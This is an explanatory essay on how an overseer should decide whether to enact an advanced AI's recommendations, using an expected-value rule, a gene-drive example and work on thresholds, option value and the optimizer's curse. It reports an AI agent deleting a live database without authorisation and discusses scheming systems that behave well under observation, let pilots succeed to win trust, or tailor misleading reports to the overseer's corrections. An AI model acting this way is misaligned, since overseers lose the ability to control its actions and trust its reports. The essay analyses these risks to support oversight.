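# Deciding whether to act on an advanced AI's recommendations

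## What is an overseer deciding when an AI recommends a course of action?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system makes a recommendation when it proposes a course of action that will happen only if somebody accepts it. The overseer is the person or institution with the authority to accept or reject the proposal, and enacting a recommendation means carrying it out. For example, a driver decides whether to take the route a navigation program recommends, and a doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug a diagnostic program recommends. Drivers and doctors usually know enough to notice a bad suggestion. The decision is much harder when the system draws on more knowledge than the overseer has, and the overseer must accept or refuse without being able to follow the reasoning or see the outcome first.

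A system that acts by itself gives nobody the chance to refuse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation while the team had agreed to change nothing. If the agent had proposed the deletion and waited, somebody could have said no. But people remain responsible whether a system acts or only recommends. When Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a discount that the airline did not allow, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

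### Alignment, misalignment and scheming

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system aim at what its overseer wants. It comes in degrees. Value agreement is how closely the system's ranking of outcomes matches the one its overseer would give on reflection. Two systems may both prefer fewer deaths but differ about how much money, or how much damage to a forest, a saved life is worth. The definition includes "on reflection" because people often ask for things they would not want if they had thought longer.

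A misaligned system aims at something its overseer would reject. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train many systems by rewarding some behaviours over others, and a system can acquire an aim that was only correlated with the reward. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial agents could still navigate well after their surroundings changed, but pursued things that had correlated with the reward in training instead of the objective their designers intended.

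An AI is scheming if it behaves well under observation so that it can pursue other aims later. This takes more capability than ordinary misalignment, because the AI must be able to tell when people can catch it. A scheming adviser would give sound recommendations for as long as bad ones would expose it, and during that time its track record would look the same to the overseer as an honest adviser's.

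### When the overseer can find out whether the advice is good

Suppose an AI proposes a mathematical proof and recommends that an engineer rely on it. A mathematician can check the proof line by line before the engineer acts, and the check works whether or not the AI was honest. Here, a recommendation is checkable if the overseer can establish that it is correct before acting on it, with acceptable effort and expense.

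Checking a recommendation often requires information that the recommendation does not contain. Li and colleagues give the example of a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the paper exists, so an overseer has to search the literature rather than reread the document. They also cite a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Anyone could have checked the quotation by opening the judgment, but the fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

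The overseer can judge other advice only by its results, but can tolerate the harm if the advice turns out to be wrong. A forecast that a river will flood on Thursday can be checked on Thursday. A city can try a new bus timetable for a month, look at the queues, and go back to the old one if the new one works badly. Nobody at the bus company has to understand why the timetable should work. Over time, these results build up a track record, which is the known outcomes of a system's past recommendations.

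Sometimes, however, the overseer learns that advice was bad only when it can no longer do anything about it. Irreversible changes are the clearest example, which is why Li and colleagues want checks to come before irreversible actions. Waiting for the outcome also doesn't help when the merit of the advice depends on disputed values. A government that floods a valley to build a dam will find out how much electricity it gets, but no measurement will show whether the valley was worth more than the electricity, because that is a disagreement about values, not a prediction.

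### An example: the gene drive

Most large recommendations combine all of this. For example, a government might ask an AI system how to rid the country of malaria, and the system might recommend releasing a gene drive to eliminate the mosquito species that carries the parasite. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, compared with about half for an ordinary gene variant, so it can spread through a wild population even when it harms the animals that carry it. A drive that makes females infertile could in principle wipe out a species.

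The ministry can check some of the advice. Laboratory staff can put the altered mosquitoes in cages and see whether the change passes on at the rate the system gave. The ministry could also run a pilot, a small or reversible trial before full adoption, by releasing the drive on an island and counting mosquitoes and malaria cases for some years. The trial will stay small only if no altered mosquito leaves by boat. But the case for the full release also rests on a long ecological argument about what feeds on the mosquito, which insect will take its place, and whether the parasite will find another carrier. The ministry's experts cannot follow that argument, and they will find out whether it is right only after the drive has spread across the mainland, when nobody can recall it. Experiments also cannot settle whether people may eliminate a species on purpose, and citizens would still disagree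 about that if every prediction came true.

The length of the ecological argument is itself a difficulty. Li and colleagues give a bound for an AI agent working through a chain of steps. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that all the earlier ones were, then *n* steps are all correct with probability at least *p* to the power *n*. With *p* at 0.95, this bound is about 51% after 13 steps and below half after 14. The same arithmetic applies to an argument in which every step has to hold. It is only a lower bound, and a later step may repair an earlier error, but an expert who finds each step of the AI's reasoning plausible has less reason to be confident in the conclusion than it may seem.

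So when the minister signs, she accepts the genetics because her staff have verified it, takes a position on the value of a species, and defers to the AI on the ecology. To defer is to adopt a system's judgement because the system made it, without having verified it. An overseer who has checked everything can accept a recommendation without deferring. The minister has not checked everything, so her decision about the mosquito depends partly on whether she should trust the AI.

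### Why no single criterion is enough

Three considerations bear on whether the ministry should go ahead: whether the system aims at what the ministry wants, whether there is good reason to trust its judgement, and whether the expected benefits of the release outweigh the expected harms. None of them settles the matter alone, though each can seem sufficient.

An adviser can share a person's values and still give dangerous advice. A devoted uncle who wants only what is best for his nephew may recommend herbal tea for what turns out to be appendicitis.

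A competent adviser can still give a bad recommendation. A financial adviser who works on commission may know which fund suits a client and still recommend one that pays a higher commission. In such cases skill makes the problem worse, because a more capable adviser is better at making a bad recommendation convincing.

A favourable balance of costs and benefits concerns the action itself and not the character of whoever proposed it, but it is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. Suppose a letter from an unknown sender asks for $10,000 and promises a 90% chance of $50,000 within the year. On those figures the expected profit is 0.9 × 50,000 − 10,000, or $35,000. But the sender wrote the figures and the recipient has no reason to believe them, so the calculation gives no reason to send the money. The ministry is in a less obvious version of the same position if its estimates of lives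 saved and of the risk to the ecosystem come from the system that recommended the release.

Justified trust is separate from whether an adviser has good aims and whether its plan is sound, even though nobody would trust an adviser with bad aims or foolish plans. Value agreement is a fact about the system, whether or not anybody knows it. Justified trust is reliance on a system's judgement that is supported by evidence about its aims and competence, so it depends on what the overseer has learned. If a system were brilliant and perfectly aligned but its makers had no evidence of this, nobody would yet be justified in trusting it. Even a trustworthy adviser may honestly report that it is 90% sure, and whether that is enough depends on what happens in the remaining 10%, which for an irreversible release could be very bad.

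### The hope that an AI which only advises is safe

One might still think that AI is dangerous mainly when it acts, and that a ministry has little to fear from advice it can always reject. The best-known statement of this hope is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend that donors support the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to AI risk. As he understood it, the Institute expected a future AI to pursue a single mathematical goal with a power that nobody could resist, and wanted to work out a safe goal beforehand. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster under this plan above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for the goal's safety, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He reasoned that "complex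 plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". For instance, the goal might be fine but the AI's model of the world might be wrong in a way that showed only after the AI had changed a great deal.

Karnofsky's alternative to an agent was a system he called a tool. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring options. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the user free to ignore it. Because a tool is not instructed to bring about a result in the world, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, though he granted that it might misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

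Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Institute, had already argued against a similar idea in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He wrote that a system that only answers questions still needs the goal of answering them, which leads to subgoals such as acquiring information and improving its own code. Karnofsky found the argument vague and thought it ignored the many powerful programs that people already use as tools. Yudkowsky replied at length. *Superintelligence 16*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarizes his reply as the claim that it is not easy to formally specify a tool that avoids catastrophe.

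The seemingly harmless step of displaying a plan is difficult because a programmer has to define which explanation of the plan is best to show. If the program selects the explanation that will make the user's beliefs most accurate, it is modelling the user's mind and choosing outputs for their effect on it. If it selects the explanation that leads to the result the user will like most, it may select a false one. Asking the program for its reasons may not help much. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only by its search through an enormous number of positions, more than any player could read.

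*Superintelligence 16* offers a partial answer to the worry about deception. The designer can have the tool search for plans that would work if someone carried them out, instead of messages that would persuade someone to carry them out. If the goal is to make paperclips, for example, a plan that would make a great many but sounds too awful to adopt will rank above a persuasive plan that would make fewer. This seems to deal with manipulation, because the search does not pick plans for being persuasive or for hiding their flaws. But the user may still not understand a plan well enough to notice that it reaches its goal in a perverse way.

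In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished oracles, genies and sovereigns, according to *Superintelligence 15*, another set of notes from the same group. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues long-range objectives by itself. Bostrom thought it less obvious than it seems that an oracle is the safest of these, partly because someone with bad intentions can still use a faithful oracle. He also considered giving genies and sovereigns a preview function that would describe what they were about to do, which is very close to a recommendation.

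According to the notes, a preview might fail because a large plan has far more consequences than any description can hold, so the system has to choose what to mention. If it is mistaken about what the overseer cares about, it may unintentionally leave out the one thing the overseer would have objected to. For example, a system that represents mosquitoes only as carriers of disease could describe the fall in child deaths in great detail and omit the bats and fish that eat mosquitoes. A preview helps most when the system suspects, but isn't sure, that some feature of the plan would trouble the overseer.

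A system that starts as an adviser may not remain one. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a good plan uses the resources of the person who asked for it as effectively as possible. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan a tool can find may be to use the tool as an agent. An overseer who accepts that recommendation gives up the chance to refuse later ones. People are also slow and scarce compared with software, so *Superintelligence 16* expects strong economic pressure to automate all of decision-making.

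The right to refuse is therefore about as useful as the overseer's ability to tell which recommendations to refuse. Karnofsky's hope is fairly plausible where people can check the advice. Bostrom himself allowed that an oracle with the wrong goals might be useful. If an answer is hard to find but easy to verify, nobody needs to trust whoever found it. The gene drive is not easy to verify, and much ordinary work may not be either if people lack the time to check it. Li and colleagues judge that verification is already falling behind the output of AI systems. They cite Google's 2026 report that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve, though this figure doesn't measure how closely the engineers read the code. They also cite a finding from early 2026 that about one biomedical paper in 277 referred to a work that does not exist.

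## When do the expected benefits justify acting?

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An overseer can compute the expected value of following a recommendation from two probabilities and three amounts. The probability that the system is aligned is *a*, and the probability that its plan works if it is aligned is *c*. *B* is the benefit if the plan works, *L* is the loss if the system is aligned but its plan fails, and *H* is the loss if the system is misaligned.

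If the system is aligned, the plan brings *B* with probability *c* and costs *L* with probability 1 − *c*, so it is worth *cB* − (1 − *c*)*L* on average. If the system is misaligned, which has probability 1 − *a*, the overseer loses *H*. Refusing changes nothing and counts as zero. The overseer should therefore enact the recommendation if

*a*[*cB* − (1 − *c*)*L*] > (1 − *a*)*H*

Suppose the ministry considering the gene drive is 95% sure that the system is aligned, and 90% sure that the release will work if it is. Eliminating malaria is worth 100 units. An honest mistake, such as a failed drive that leaves the country with a new pest, means a loss of 50. A misaligned system might have chosen the drive because it would cause ecological damage that the ministry would never accept, which means a loss of 2,000. These figures are illustrative, and the unit could be a thousand lives or a billion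 dollars.

If the system is aligned, the release has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. The chance of alignment is 95%, so this case contributes 0.95 × 85 = 80.75. The 5% chance of misalignment, with a loss of 2,000, subtracts 0.05 × 2,000 = 100. The expected value of the release is 80.75 − 100 = −19.25, so the ministry should refuse, even though it thinks the system is almost certainly aligned and the plan will probably work.

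The action threshold is the probability of alignment above which enacting the recommendation has positive expected value. Setting the two sides of the rule equal and solving for *a* gives *H* / (*H* + 85), which is 2,000/2,085, or about 0.959. The ministry needs odds of about 23.5 to 1 that the system is aligned, because the harm from a misaligned system is about 23.5 times the average gain from an aligned one.

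The rule simplifies by treating every misaligned system as harmful, but a misaligned system may recommend a good plan, either because the plan happens to serve its aims or as a way to earn trust. *H* should therefore be an average over everything a misaligned system might recommend in the same situation. If half of those recommendations were as good as an aligned system's and half caused a loss of 2,000, then *H* would be (2,000 − 85)/2 = 957.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.918, and the ministry should go ahead.

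### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors often have to treat patients before they know what is wrong. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. In their model, the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient and the harm is what it does to a healthy one. A benefit of 85 and a harm of 2,000 again give a threshold of 0.959, so the ministry's rule is the same, with the probability of alignment replacing the probability of disease.

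The threshold for acting can vary widely between treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. Doctors want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy. The threshold for acting on AI advice varies too. A person can follow a film recommendation from a system they barely trust, because a bad film wastes only an evening.

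*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a hospital that receives treatment advice from an AI that wants either to help or to hurt it. Treating a patient correctly is worth 1, and treating one wrongly is worth −1. When the hospital's existing data already predict fairly well who needs treatment, it should rely on the AI as fully as it can if the probability of misalignment is below one half, and otherwise give the AI no influence. The ministry needs far more confidence because its possible loss is much larger than its possible gain.

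*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) derives the same kind of ratio for a person who combines their own confidence with an AI's. The ratio is the probability of being wrong above which the person should not act. For the ministry, it is 85/2,085, or about 4.1%.

### What a check is worth

The ministry can also delay its decision and check the system first. Suppose it can pay 5 units for a check that catches half of all misaligned systems and never raises a false alarm, and it refuses to release the drive if the check finds misalignment. The probability that the system is misaligned and the ministry releases the drive then falls from 0.05 to 0.025, which reduces the expected harm from 100 to 50. The expected value becomes 80.75 − 50 − 5 = 25.75.

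The check is valuable because a pass would change the ministry's decision from refusing to acting. A system that passes is aligned with probability 0.95/0.975, or about 0.974, which is above the threshold. Without the check, the ministry would refuse and get zero, so it should be willing to pay up to 30.75 for the check. If no possible result could move *a* across the threshold, the check would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

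At a price of 5, the check only needs to catch more than about 24% of misaligned systems to be worth buying. False alarms reduce its value because they make the ministry discard good plans. If the check also rejected a tenth of aligned systems, the expected value would fall from 25.75 to about 17.7.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds testing to the doctor's options, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold. With the original check, the ministry's two thresholds are about 0.926 and 0.995. At 0.90, even a system that passed would be too risky, and at 0.999 the check would not prevent enough harm to be worth doing.

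### What a pilot is worth

The ministry could also start with a pilot on an island. Suppose success there is worth 10 units, a failure by an aligned system does 5 units of damage, and a misaligned system can do only 50. The expected value is 0.95 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5) − 0.05 × 50, or about 5.6. The ministry should accept the pilot and refuse the full release, even though its doubts are the same in both cases.

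The pilot is worthwhile because confining it to an island reduces the worst harm by a factor of forty but the benefit by only a factor of ten. If the benefit and both losses had all fallen by a factor of ten, the expected value would be a tenth of −19.25, which is still negative. If the altered mosquitoes escaped, though, the *H* of the pilot could be close to the *H* of the full release.

A pilot also gives the ministry information for the larger decision, mostly about *c*. If mosquito numbers fall on the island, the drive probably works as the geneticists thought. But even if the pilot made the ministry certain that the plan would work assuming the system was aligned, the expected value of the full release would still be 0.95 × 100 − 100 = −5. Evidence about *c* can't justify the full release by itself, because the ministry's main worry is *a*.

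A successful pilot raises *a* only if an aligned system's pilot is more likely to succeed than a misaligned system's. Suppose an aligned system's pilot succeeds 90% of the time. If a misaligned system's pilot succeeded only 30% of the time, a success would raise *a* from 0.95 to about 0.983, and the full release would pass the threshold. A misaligned system's pilot might fail that often if the system had a crude wrong aim that already showed on a small scale. But a scheming system would let the pilot succeed to get the full release. If a misaligned system's pilot always succeeded, a success would lower *a* slightly, to about 0.945.

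*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) discusses a similar problem in drilling for oil off California. Exploratory wells show whether there is enough oil to sell, but usually not what an oil field would do to the environment, which takes separate scientific research. In the same way, the ministry can learn from the island whether the drive spreads, but it needs separate evidence about the system's aims.

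*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) simulates a person who repeatedly chooses between deciding alone and delegating to an AI, and who learns from the results which works better. In these preliminary simulations, the person converges on the better policy. The paper cautions that people can learn less by trial and error as the stakes rise. An overseer could tolerate a hundred bad restaurant recommendations while learning when to delegate, but a hundred bad gene drives would do too much harm.

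### When it is better to wait

Suppose new evidence raises *a* to 0.97. The expected value of the release is then 0.97 × 85 − 0.03 × 2,000 = 22.45, so under the rule the ministry should go ahead. But it may do better by waiting. If a year of research would reveal for certain whether the system is misaligned, the ministry could release the drive in the 97% of cases where the system is aligned and refuse in the other 3%. The expected value would then be 0.97 × 85 = 82.45. The difference of 60 is the option value, which is the gain from delaying the decision until the ministry knows more.

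Arrow and Fisher introduced this idea, also called quasi-option value, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In the basic model, someone decides whether to develop a piece of land now or later. Waiting keeps both choices open, because developed land cannot return to wilderness. A decision maker who uses today's average forecast and ignores what next year will reveal is biased towards developing now. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher writes the option value as the average value of the best choices made after learning minus the value of the best choice made before learning. It is never negative, because a person can always ignore new information. Fisher also shows that it is mathematically the same as the value of postponing an investment in the theory of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compare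 an investment opportunity to a financial option to buy a share.

Acting now can be right even when the option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann criticise an earlier paper for treating a positive option value as proof that waiting is right. People die of malaria while the ministry waits. If the option value is 60, the ministry should release the drive now only if the harm from a year's delay exceeds 60. Arrow and Fisher also wrote that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

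*Metis AI* (2026), which discusses tasks that are hard to hand over to AI, concludes from this literature that irreversible actions need a substantially higher threshold. That is true of the ministry if waiting loses little and is informative. If a year's delay means a loss of 10 and the research would settle the question of alignment, the ministry should release the drive immediately only if *a* is above 0.995, rather than 0.959. But if the ministry would learn nothing during the year, the threshold stays at 0.959. Irreversibility matters here only because the overseer expects to learn something. Fisher and Hanemann also warn against adding option value to the calculation as a separate item. If the ministry has already compared releasing now with deciding next year, it has already included option value.

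### What refusing costs

The calculation so far gives refusing a value of zero, which is reasonable if the ministry can carry on as before. The malaria deaths that the release would prevent are already in *B*, so they should not be counted again as a loss from refusing. But conditions may get worse than they are today without the drive, for example if mosquitoes are becoming resistant to the insecticides that now control malaria. If refusing leads to a loss of *R*, the ministry should compare −19.25 with −*R* and release the drive if *R* is greater than 19.25.

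In their general rule, Herrmann and colleagues compare the AI's expected results with those a person would get by deciding alone, so an imperfectly aligned system can be worth using if the person's own decisions would be worse. For example, a village with no doctor has more reason to follow a diagnostic program than a hospital full of specialists does.

A rival can make refusing worse. If a drug company waits a year to check an AI's recommendation and a competitor doesn't, the company may lose the whole market. But a rival doesn't always make acting the better choice. Suppose that if the ministry refuses, there is a 50% chance that a neighbouring country will release the same drive on the same system's advice and that the mosquitoes will cross the border. If the ministry's country would get the same benefits and harms whoever releases the drive, refusing has an expected value of half of −19.25,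 or about −9.6, which is still better than the −19.25 from releasing it. The neighbour gives the ministry a reason to release the drive only if the ministry would lose something by letting the neighbour do it instead.

Deadlines also make checks harder to justify, because the time a check takes counts against it. The ministry's check is worth doing as long as the total loss it causes, including from delay, stays under 30.75. If the check would delay the drive until after a deadly epidemic, the ministry might have to decide without it. Time pressure can even tempt an overseer to hand over such decisions entirely. The overseer should find out where the deadline comes from, because if the AI supplied it, the estimated loss from refusing also depends on trusting the AI.

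*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, favours neither speed nor patience in general. Committing early makes sense if the immediate profit is large, the company will learn a lot from real use, and it can fit later improvements into what it has built. A pilot makes sense if it teaches the company something that will still be useful with the next generation of AI. So counting a company's pilots is not enough to tell whether it is being too cautious.

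### The optimizer's curse

The ministry may have got its estimates of *c* and *B* from the system that proposed the drive. The ministry cannot get *a* that way, since a misaligned system would also claim to be aligned, and it shouldn't get *H* that way either. The estimates of *c* and *B* may also be unreliable, even though both describe what happens if the system is aligned, and an aligned system would report them honestly. Even honest estimates are usually too high if they belong to the plan that looked best.

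Suppose an honest AI considers ten plans, each with a true value of zero. Its estimates of their value have random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and it recommends the plan with the highest estimate. On average, that plan will look worth about 1.54. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their results, in which the best-looking of three worthless plans looks worth 0.85 on average.

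The best of a hundred worthless plans looks worth about 2.5. A system that can search more widely than any human planner will therefore tend to exaggerate more, even if each estimate is as accurate as before. But the exaggeration grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of √(2 ln *N*) for the average maximum of *N* such draws, so the best of a million worthless plans will look worth no more than about 5.3 on average.

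Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The plan that looks best has an estimate at least as high as the estimate for the plan that really is best, but its true value is no higher than that plan's. Since the estimate for the plan that really is best is correct on average, the estimate for the plan that looks best must be either correct or too high on average.

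The optimizer's curse is weaker when some plans are much better than others, because the best plan is then usually chosen on its merits. But the curse disappears more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error that a colleague found in their simulation. With three plans whose true values are −1, 0 and 1, the chosen plan's value is overestimated by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

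Errors shared by all the options also weaken the curse. If an AI has overestimated how many people catch malaria, all its prevention plans will look too good, and choosing the best-looking one adds little further exaggeration. But the ministry would still be comparing an overrated plan with doing nothing, so this is not very reassuring.

The curse can affect even an overseer who receives only one plan, if the overseer accepts it only when its estimate is positive. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The measurement will usually show that the change is harmful. When the change looks beneficial and is accepted, the measurement is too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average.

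The same thing happens outside such models. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn that estimates of a policy's benefits are too optimistic when they come from a model fitted to data, and use refugee matching as a case study. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tests robots that choose movements by searching for plans that score highly on a program trained on human preferences. On a task with a drawer, searching harder could raise the program's score while the true result got worse, though it still helped on a task with a window. The usual check on held-out data gave no warning of the failures, so the paper concludes that people can check a scoring program only on the kinds of plan that the search will find.

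### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend a correction known as shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose similar public health programmes have been worth 40 units on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and that the AI's estimates also have a random error with a standard deviation of 30. The AI estimates that the gene drive would be worth 100. The corrected estimate is

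40 + [30² / (30² + 30²)] × (100 − 40) = 70

The fraction in brackets is one half here. It is close to one if the AI's estimates are very accurate and close to zero if they are mostly noise. In the example with ten worthless plans, the true values do not vary, so the fraction is zero and the apparent value of 1.54 is corrected to zero. If the prior figures are right, the corrected estimates are correct on average, even for the winning plan.

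For the ministry, replacing 100 with 70 reduces the average gain from an aligned system from 85 to 0.9 × 70 − 5 = 58. The action threshold rises to 2,000/2,058, or about 0.972. A system that is 96.5% likely to be aligned would pass the original threshold but not the corrected one.

Shrinkage depends on the errors being random and reasonably well-behaved. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. An AI can produce three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed scoring rule gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. If the AI answers without searching, it gives the worst answer only 2% of the time, so higher scores usually go with better answers and the scoring rule looks quite good. But if the AI generates 100 random answers and picks the one with the highest score, it has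 about an 87% chance of picking the worst answer. Shrinking all the scores by half would not help, because their order would stay the same.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses cases where very large errors in estimating a plan's value are more common than very large true values. An extremely high estimate is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely good plan. Depending on how common such errors are, choosing plans with ever higher estimates can become useless or even lead to worse results.

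### When an adversary chooses the errors

A misaligned system may also choose its errors deliberately, and no fixed discount is safe if the system knows what the discount is. For example, if it knows that the ministry will move every estimate halfway towards 40, it can report 160 to make the ministry believe 100. If the ministry becomes suspicious of very high estimates, the system has a reason to report more modest ones.

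An adversary may not need to exaggerate. Fudenberg and Liang describe a hospital that knows that 40% of its patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. An attribute divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the hospital asks an AI how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. Suppose the patients who need treatment are exactly the 40% group. A misaligned AI can say that nobody in that group needs it and that two thirds of the other group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the AI's answer is consistent with everything the hospital knows. The hospital then treats the entire 60% group, none of whom need it.

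Since the hospital cannot correct the report, Fudenberg and Liang recommend limiting how many patients it can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the hospital gives the AI an attribute that separates 1% of the patients from the rest, a misaligned AI can cause the hospital to mistreat at most 1% of them. It cannot make the hospital treat the other 99%, because that would contradict what the hospital already knows. The same limit means that an aligned AI can help at most 1% of patients.

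When the hospital knows less, partially limiting the AI's influence can be the best policy. If 40% of patients need treatment, the hospital should rely fully on an AI whose probability of misalignment is below one third, and not at all if that probability is above one half. Between those thresholds, it should let the AI influence the treatment of about a fifth of the patients. The ministry's island pilot similarly limits the damage without depending on the system's honesty.

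### The objection that the probabilities are invented

One might object that nobody knows the probability that an advanced AI is aligned, so the calculation only makes a guess look mathematical. Ben-Haim raises a similar objection to shrinkage when he wonders where the prior probabilities are supposed to come from. The objection has some force, because the figure of 0.95 did not come from counting how many similar systems turned out to be aligned, and a minister who wanted the gene drive could easily have written 0.97.

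But the ministry only needs to know whether *a* is above 0.959. If its experts disagree about whether the probability is 0.80 or 0.94, they don't need to settle it, because the ministry should refuse either way. If their estimates range from 0.94 to 0.98, the disagreement could change the decision, so the ministry has a good reason to pay for a check. It can test the other numbers the same way, changing one at a time to find where the decision changes, which is a simple form of sensitivity analysis.

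| Quantity | Value in the example | Value at which releasing the drive breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, probability of alignment | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| *c*, probability that the plan works if the system is aligned | 0.9 | None: even certain success gives −5 |
| *B*, benefit | 100 | About 122.5 |
| *L*, loss from an honest mistake | 50 | None: even no loss gives −14.5 |
| *H*, loss from a misaligned system | 2,000 | 1,615 |

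More laboratory work on *c* alone will therefore not change the ministry's decision. The ministry would do better to find out whether a misaligned system could do 2,000 units of damage, since a figure of 1,500 would be enough to reverse the answer. A minister can still choose numbers that give the result she wants, but other people can now see which number she had to change.

Ben-Haim describes a method that uses no probabilities. The overseer decides on the worst acceptable result, then works out how far each estimate could be too high before the plan falls below it. Suppose the gene drive has an estimated value of 100 with a typical error of 40, and distributing bed nets has an estimated value of 60 with a typical error of 10. If the ministry needs at least 20, the estimate for the drive can be too high by two typical errors and the estimate for the nets by four, so the nets are more robust.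 If it needs at least 55, the margins are about 1.1 typical errors for the drive and 0.5 for the nets, so the drive is more robust. The ministry still has to judge how large a typical error is, which is hard if the estimates come from a system that may be deceiving it.

Ranges are least helpful when the possible harm is enormous. If *H* were a million instead of 2,000, the action threshold would be above 99.99%, and the ministry cannot tell whether its confidence should be 99.9% or 99.999%. It can usually achieve more then by changing the plan than by improving its estimate of *a*. For example, it could ask for a gene drive that dies out after a few generations. If this reduced the benefit in the original example from 100 to 60 and the worst harm from 2,000 to 500, the expected value would be 0.95 × (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 50) − 0.05 × 500, or about 21.6. The ministry could then go ahead without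 trusting the system any more than before.

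## How much does it matter whether the AI shares the overseer's values?

The decision rule in the last section treats every system as either aligned or misaligned. But most advisers' aims differ slightly from those of the people they advise. A surgeon may be slightly too inclined to operate, but a person with a bad knee still does well to ask one. In economists' standard model of such advice, a fairly large difference in aims can do less harm than the listener's own ignorance.

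### Advice from an expert with a known bias

Suppose a city council has to decide how much to spend on flood defences. The best amount for the council is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million, and only the city's engineer knows what it is. The council knows that the engineer always wants to spend $10 million more than that amount.

The council can't just ask the engineer for a figure and subtract $10 million, because the engineer can allow for whatever correction the council uses. If the right amount is $40 million, the engineer wants the council to spend $50 million, and will say $60 million if the council subtracts $10 million, or $70 million if it subtracts $20 million.

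*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much an adviser can credibly tell a listener when their interests differ. Economists call such advice cheap talk because giving it has no direct effect on either side's payoff and commits nobody to anything. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth.

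The council's engineer can use at most two intervals, and says that the right amount is either under or over $30 million. The council then spends the middle of that interval, which is $15 million or $65 million. The engineer has no reason to lie. If the right amount is $29 million, the engineer would like to spend $39 million, which is closer to $15 million than to $65 million. If it is $31 million, the engineer would like to spend $41 million, which is closer to $65 million. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, shows that in general each interval must be longer than the one before it by four times the bias. With a bias of $10 million, three intervals would take up more than $120 million, and the range is only $100 million.

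If we measure spending in units of $100 million, the right amount lies between 0 and 1 and the bias *b* is 0.1. The council's loss is the square of the difference between what it spends and what it should have spent. If it ignores the engineer, its best choice is to spend 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. An interval of width *w* adds *w*³/12 to the average loss, so if the council listens to the engineer, its average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

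### Letting the expert decide

The council could also let the engineer choose the amount. The engineer will then always spend 0.1 too much, for a loss of *b*², or 0.01. That is about a third of the loss from listening to the engineer's advice. The loss is smaller, even though the council knows the engineer is biased, because an engineer who makes the decision has nobody to mislead and uses everything they know.

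With *n* intervals, the average loss from listening is 1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3. Here *n* can be any whole number for which 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1, and the largest such *n* gives the smallest loss.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Loss from listening | Loss from delegating | Loss from ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
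| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 | 0.083 |

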